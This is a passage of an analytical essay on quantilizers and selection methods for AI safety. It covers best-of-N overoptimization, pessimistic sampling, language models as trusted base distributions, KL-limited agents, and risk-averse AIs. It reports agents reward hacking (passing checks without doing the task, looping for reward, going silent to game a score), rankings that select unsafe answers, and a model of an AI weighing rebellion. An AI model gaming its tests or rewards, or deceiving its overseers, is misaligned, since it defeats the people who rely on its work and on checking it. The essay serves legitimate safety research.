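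Taylor's limit on hidden costs grows with N because it starts from the average error, whereas this one grows with √N because it starts from the root-mean-square error. In the trading example with a hidden cost of 100 for manipulation, the average error is 0.1 and the root-mean-square error is 3.16. At N = 10, Taylor's limit on the damage is 1 and the square-root limit is 10. Taylor's limit is tighter until N = 1,000, where both are 100, and looser above that.

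Uniform coverage is a demanding condition because a single answer with a very large ratio makes C very large. Huang and colleagues also use a milder measure, which averages the ratio over the better policy's answers. Under this measure, the best possible method has a shortfall roughly proportional to ε, but best-of-N can only guarantee one proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of N. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Best-of-N has the weaker guarantee because N controls both how many answers it examines and how strongly it selects among them.

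Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the two. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Use the scores to calculate a cut-off λ for a chosen penalty strength β.
3. Give every answer below the cut-off a weight of zero, and every answer above it a weight of (score − λ)/β.
4. Go through a batch of answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. If the method accepts none, it returns one further draw.

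This approximates the best distribution under a penalty on χ², the measure of distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used for agents that take many steps. Like a quantilizer, the pessimistic method discards everything below a cut-off, but it favours higher scores among the answers that remain. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the largest probability ratio is 10, it keeps the top fifth of answers. The answers it returns have an average quantile of 0.933, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

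For a given β, the largest ratio is at most about R/β, however many answers the method draws. Extra draws make the approximation more accurate without weakening the guarantee. A quantilizer with a fixed q has the same advantage. When q is 0.1, drawing 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 gives a better estimate of the top tenth without making the selection stricter.

Huang and colleagues don't cite Taylor, and neither do Kwa and colleagues, though the latter cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who mention quantilizers. Huang and colleagues' measure comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on recorded data and has long used such ratios to judge whether the data cover a new policy's behaviour. The mathematics seems to have developed separately in that field and in work on quantilizers.

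### Measuring over-selection

Best-of-N sampling gave OpenAI encouraging early results in WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions. Choosing the best of only four answers noticeably improved people's ratings. Best-of-64 did better than the company's reinforcement learning model, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites.

Finding the point where selection starts to do harm is expensive if people must judge every answer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on preference labels from the gold model, then used the proxies to select answers. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

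Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-N, the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", even though it allows for steady improvement. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to search for a higher one at a larger N.

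One controlled test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, generated by Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. The proxy was designed to agree with the true reward except among the top answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The test compared ordinary best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which chooses at random among the N draws but favours higher scores to a degree that developers can adjust. Even when the mismatch affected only the top 5 per cent of answers, soft best-of-N achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50.

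With 50 draws, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one comes from the misleading top 5 per cent, in which case best-of-50 chooses from that group. A quantilizer with the same cap, q = 0.02, always chooses from that group. Its guarantee limits the harm from errors whose location is unknown, but it does worse than best-of-N when the errors are known to be at the top.

The researchers also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences and used them to select among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and adjusting N or the strength of the preference recovered the peak. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, it was best to leave the original model unchanged. Their tuning method needs a sample of true scores, so it helps only if developers can obtain some reliable judgements. The paper's discussion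 of earlier work doesn't mention quantilizers.

Huang and colleagues tested language models on problems with known answers, so they could measure true performance directly. They drew 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, another small model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
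|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic method helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours it, because the researchers reported its results at the best penalty strength but did not choose the best N for best-of-N. Many differences on this and two other tests were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because each answer is either right or wrong. The two measures of coverage are then equal for a policy that picks evenly among the correct answers, so their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N will be nearly optimal.

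Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this kind of pessimism is too cautious because it treats all unusual answers alike. They instead lower the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from each answer's score and return the answer with the highest corrected score.

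The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Familiarity alone" means choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score.

| Test | Best-of-N at its peak | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512, corrected scores | Best-of-512, familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
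| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K, yet it also helped on the harder maths of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. On those two tests, ignoring the reward model's score worked better than correcting it, so the score had evidently become a poor guide to which of the 512 answers was best.

This method still has a cap of N because it returns one of N draws, and its worst-case guarantee is no better than best-of-N's. Its advantage comes from extra knowledge about where the errors are. Gillen's agent, which relies more on its estimates for familiar policies than for strange ones, benefits in the same way.

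Developers may also remove unsafe answers before ranking the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that ranking can undo some of this protection. The filter will let a few unsafe answers through, and if the reward model tends to score those highest, best-of-N will select them. In the paper's toy simulation, 1 per cent of all answers were unsafe but passed the filter, and their scores varied much more than those of safe answers. These unsafe answers made up about 2 per cent of the answers returned at N = 1 and 99.96 per cent at N = 8,192.

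Their test with real models used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, they drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removed those that a safety model rejected, and ranked the rest with the Beaver reward model. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was safe. The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1 per cent at N = 1 to 13.4 per cent at N = 256. When they ranked the same answers with the Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8 per cent.

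The filter and the answers were identical for both reward models, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, there was no safe answer to choose from in 1.6 per cent of cases with either model. An unsafe answer outscored every safe one in 11.7 per cent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork. With Skywork, a version of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method chose unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, more often than best-of-N did, because it relied less on a ranking that happened to favour safe answers.

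Wachi and colleagues, who don't cite Taylor, distinguish between unsafe answers that pass the filter and the extra weight that ranking gives them. Limiting the distance from the filtered distribution controls only the extra weight. A quantilizer has the same limitation. If 9.1 per cent of the original model's answers are unsafe, a 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee allows up to 91 per cent of its choices to be unsafe, so the guarantee is useful only if the original model's rate of unsafe answers is much lower than 9.1 per cent.

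## Can a language model be the trusted distribution

When Taylor proposed quantilizers, nobody knew how to train a reliable imitator of human behaviour. By 2022, developers had something close to one in base language models, which they train only to predict text, most of it written by people, before any training on rewards. A base model therefore approximates a distribution over what people would write next. Since people write plans, instructions and computer programs, this distribution covers many actions, and sampling from it takes little compute.

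### Jermyn's argument

Adam Jermyn examined this approach in July 2022 in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He wanted a distribution over the actions a good human would take when doing a given task. Nobody can write such a distribution down, but a developer could prompt a language model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and will now describe how. The model would probably continue with a good person's plan, but it might continue with the plan of someone who wrongly believes they are good, because such a person could have written the same opening. Jermyn thought it would be hard to get the intended kind of person reliably, but that it might be possible if developers asked only for kinds of people who are common in the training text.

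He would trust a distribution if one could sample from it many times and never get a bad output. A single sample is about as safe as an action by a random good person, and only about as useful. It is very unlikely to lead to a world takeover or to solve a problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

Developers can get more from the model by asking for the work of an extremely capable person. This can produce the best human work, but it also makes bad outcomes more likely. Jermyn imagines a biologist whose beneficial invention unintentionally makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Developers can also draw many samples and keep the best. The model may then produce the work of a biologist more capable than any likely to be alive, or of a real biologist having the best insight of their life. It may also produce the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be a good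 human biologist.

Suppose one sample in a million is dangerous. A batch of 1,000 samples has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a dangerous one, and a batch of a million has a 63 per cent chance. If the dangerous plans score highest, best-of-N returns one whenever the batch contains one. A 0.001-quantilizer would choose one about once in 1,000 decisions, even if it drew a million samples each time. But after 1,000 decisions, it would have a 63 per cent chance of having chosen at least one.

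The prompt can weaken the guarantee in the same way that selection does. If only one writer in 1,000 fits the prompt's description, the prompt can make a plan up to 1,000 times as likely as it was among all writers. A 0.1-quantilizer that samples from the prompted model can multiply that by up to 10, making the plan up to 10,000 times as likely. Designers can ignore the factor of 1,000 if they have separate reasons to trust the narrower group.

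Asking for better results also makes it more likely that the imagined author isn't human. Suppose the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance that the text was written by an AI posing as a human. If humans achieve the requested result one time in 1,000 and such AIs achieve it half the time, the AIs account for about 5 per cent of the successes. If the result is so hard that humans achieve it one time in a million and the AIs one time in 100, the AIs account for half of the successes.

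Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more capable. He therefore doubted that quantilizing makes such models much more useful for alignment. His argument shows that danger and capability can rise together, but not that they must rise at the same rate. In the earlier example of the bridge designer, better designs brought no extra manipulation because design quality and manipulation were unrelated under the base distribution.

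### The case for mild selection

A commenter replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model, such as maximizers, rather than safer than the generative model itself. This holds if the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require very strong selection.

Mild selection is most useful for tasks the model already completes occasionally, as in the earlier example of the coffee-making robot. Jermyn's objection is stronger for tasks that people almost never complete, which need a very small q.

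The same commenter considered the trade-off between selection and safety fairly unimportant, and thought the greater danger was that the training distribution had never been safe. They also suggested that developers who had solved the safety problem could avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected outputs.

Another commenter argued that the guarantee holds only if hidden costs have an upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem requires only a finite average cost under the base distribution, but designers still need an upper limit to estimate that average from samples.

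A third proposal was to raise the standard of the model's work gradually. Developers would ask for the work of a fairly good biologist, train the model on its own outputs, and repeat. As the outputs improved, the same request would produce better work. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer. Jermyn thought it might prevent a sudden switch from imitating humans to imitating a deceptive AI, but was not very reassured, because a series of small improvements could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. The selection also compounds, since each round builds on the outputs of the last, as in the cross-entropy method.

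### Unsafe text, other AIs and long documents

A language model learns from scams, malicious code and bad advice as well as from sensible plans. Developers can filter the training text, but whatever the filter misses remains in the distribution, and a quantilizer may favour it if it scores well.

Text also misrepresents how often people do things, because news and fiction cover unusual acts more than ordinary ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the trading plans that a model writes involve market manipulation, although real traders attempt it only 0.1 per cent of the time. If manipulative plans score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that samples from the model will choose one 20 per cent of the time. If it sampled from real traders' plans, it would do so 1 per cent of the time.

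Text written by other AIs is another source of trouble. It may be in the training data, and also in the prompt when several agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat by writing work that passed an automated check without doing the task properly. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record of earlier work. Of the agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen only an empty record.

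Vaid tested finished agents, which have had much more training than a base model, so the figures may not carry over to base models. They do show how much a model's behaviour can depend on its prompt. In networks of 256 agents, 2 per cent of those without a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 44 per cent of those with one. A 0.1-quantilizer can cheat at most ten times as often as its base distribution. If designers used such an agent as the base distribution and measured the lower rate, they would calculate that the quantilizer cheats at most 20 per cent of the time. Next to a cheating neighbour, ten times the base rate is more than 100 per cent, so the quantilizer could cheat every time without violating the guarantee.

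An imitator's small errors can also add up over a long document. A lemma in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on this. Suppose that an imitator gives every token in a document a probability of at least ℓ, and that each of these probabilities is within δ of the true human one. For a document of n tokens, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is then at most:

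n × δ / (ℓ − δ)

If ℓ is 1 per cent, δ is 0.01 percentage points and the document has 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 10.1 nats, a factor of about 24,000. A 0.1-quantilizer could multiply this by another factor of 10. Errors may partly cancel, so the actual factor may be smaller. But real models give many tokens a probability far below 1 per cent, and the same error can change the ratio much more for those tokens.

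### Why closeness to an imitator is not enough

A model may also face situations unlike anything in its training data. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an agent that maximizes a reward but must keep a low KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people. They mention quantilizing as a closely related approach. Staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the people, so it may be less cautious than they are.

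Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it one time in 1,000. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would. Training an imitator doesn't limit the agent's divergence from the person.

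An imitator has good reason to make this kind of error. In a new situation it cannot be sure what the person would do, so it must leave some probability for actions that the person would in fact refuse. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal version of such an imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. Their proof works as follows:

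1. Take any program that predicts the person, and add an instruction to start pursuing near-maximal reward once a certain event has happened. The event must be one that has never happened before.
2. If the addition takes Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 1/2^Δ of the original's weight. Δ is small when the event and the reward are easy to describe.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weights.
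4. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least about 1/2^Δ of its probability. The agent can then adopt that policy at a KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it goes on following it.

This argument doesn't depend on how cautious the person is. More data from the person helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and new ones keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving car developers, who keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

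Limiting the total change in probability instead of the KL divergence would be worse, because the agent could then move some probability to the reward-maximizing action even if the imitator were perfect and the person never took that action. A KL limit and a quantilizer both rule out any action with zero probability under the imitator.

A quantilizer that chooses once among whole policies is less exposed to the reward-seeking policy than an agent with a KL limit. Suppose the imitator gives that policy a probability of about one in a million, or about 20 bits. A KL limit of 20 bits lets the agent follow the policy every time, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer would follow it at most one time in 100,000. The quantilizer loses this advantage if it selects separately at every step.

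### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral, a language model close to the state of the art at the time. In a written conversation, Mixtral played a student and the agent played a teacher. The agent received a higher reward when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation.

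With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned the neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more replies. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of it.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. That budget is enough to turn an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 into a certainty. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. The agent had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it.

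In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent.

These results come from three training runs with each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth in which the agent had learned too little. They confirm that a KL-limited agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's. But silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward, so the experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies are simple when they come close to the maximum reward. A quantilizer would also have acted differently. If Mixtral produced a silent teacher in one conversation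 out of 22,000, a 0.1-quantilizer that chose among whole conversations would pick such a conversation at most once in 2,200 times.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 2 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator assigns it zero. When the models disagree, the assigned probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

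If the set includes the correct model, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator then guarantees at least as strict a limit on KL divergence from the person. Similarly, if a quantilizer makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, it also makes that action at most 1/q times as likely as the person does. The correct model stays in the set with high probability if the designers set the threshold for inclusion low enough.

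A low threshold lets in more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. An earlier theorem shows that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time, because the sum of the cubed probabilities is finite. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it. Training several models and comparing their predictions might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all overlook the same possibility.

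### Practice in late 2026

Leading developers now go beyond prediction and light tuning with human ratings. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe reasoning models as systems trained fundamentally by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a computer can verify, such as a reward for writing a program that passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this training and training on human ratings share the standard KL-penalized objective and differ only in the source of the reward. Many of the algorithms in use only approximate this objective, and even the exact objective lacks a quantilizer's cap.

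The finished model could serve as a new base distribution, but it may already have learned to exploit flawed scores. Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models on small grid environments converted into text. In a version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also scored well on a test of whether agents resist interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the hidden measure of safety grew.

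Newer agents differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows how often a 0.1-quantilizer could cheat if it used the agent as its base distribution and treated each run as one action.

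| Agent | Runs with cheating | Limit for a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 100% |

The quantilizer would reach these limits only if cheating scored higher than nearly all honest work. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 90 per cent of runs and cheats in 0.8 per cent, and both get full marks. A 0.1-quantilizer that treats equal scores alike will then cheat in about 0.9 per cent of its runs. If the task is so hard that only 1 per cent of runs succeed honestly, the quantilizer will cheat in the full 8 per cent. An agent that rarely cheats is therefore a reasonable base distribution for tasks it usually solves, but much less so for tasks it rarely solves.

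No paper from a leading laboratory appears to report using a quantilizer by that name. The closest published method is probably the one by Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a language model to imitate best-of-N. They also trained a separate model to estimate an answer's quantile directly, instead of comparing the answer with a batch of others. With N = 8, this worked about as well as the original method. A quantilizer could use such a model to check whether an answer belongs to the top tenth, although errors in the estimates would weaken the quantilizer's cap.

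### Risk-averse AIs

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes a different safeguard, which is to train AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. When a reader of the Forethought newsletter brought up Taylor's paper, the reply, evidently from Thornley or MacAskill, called it a cool idea, similar in spirit to theirs, and added, "I think 'How would you actually train a quantilizer?' is an open problem."

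That is too pessimistic for mild selection, since anyone with a base model and a score can run a 0.1-quantilizer by sampling. It is fair for the harder version of the problem that Christiano had raised in 2015, which is to train an agent that selects much more strongly, needs only one draw and still stays within the cap.

Unlike quantilizing, risk aversion changes what the AI values rather than how it chooses, so a risk-averse AI can still maximize expected utility and needs no trusted distribution. Risk aversion is meant to make rebellion unattractive to an AI whose goals have turned out wrong. In one of Forethought's examples, the AI has the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that there is a 51 per cent chance humans would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate,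 even if a successful rebellion would win it the universe.

Such an offer would fail with an AI that was almost certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill recommend risk aversion as one line of defence among several. One reader of the Forethought newsletter thought it was also necessary to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished its task. Diminishing returns would not be enough to prevent this, for the same reason a limited goal doesn't stop the AI that paints one car pink.
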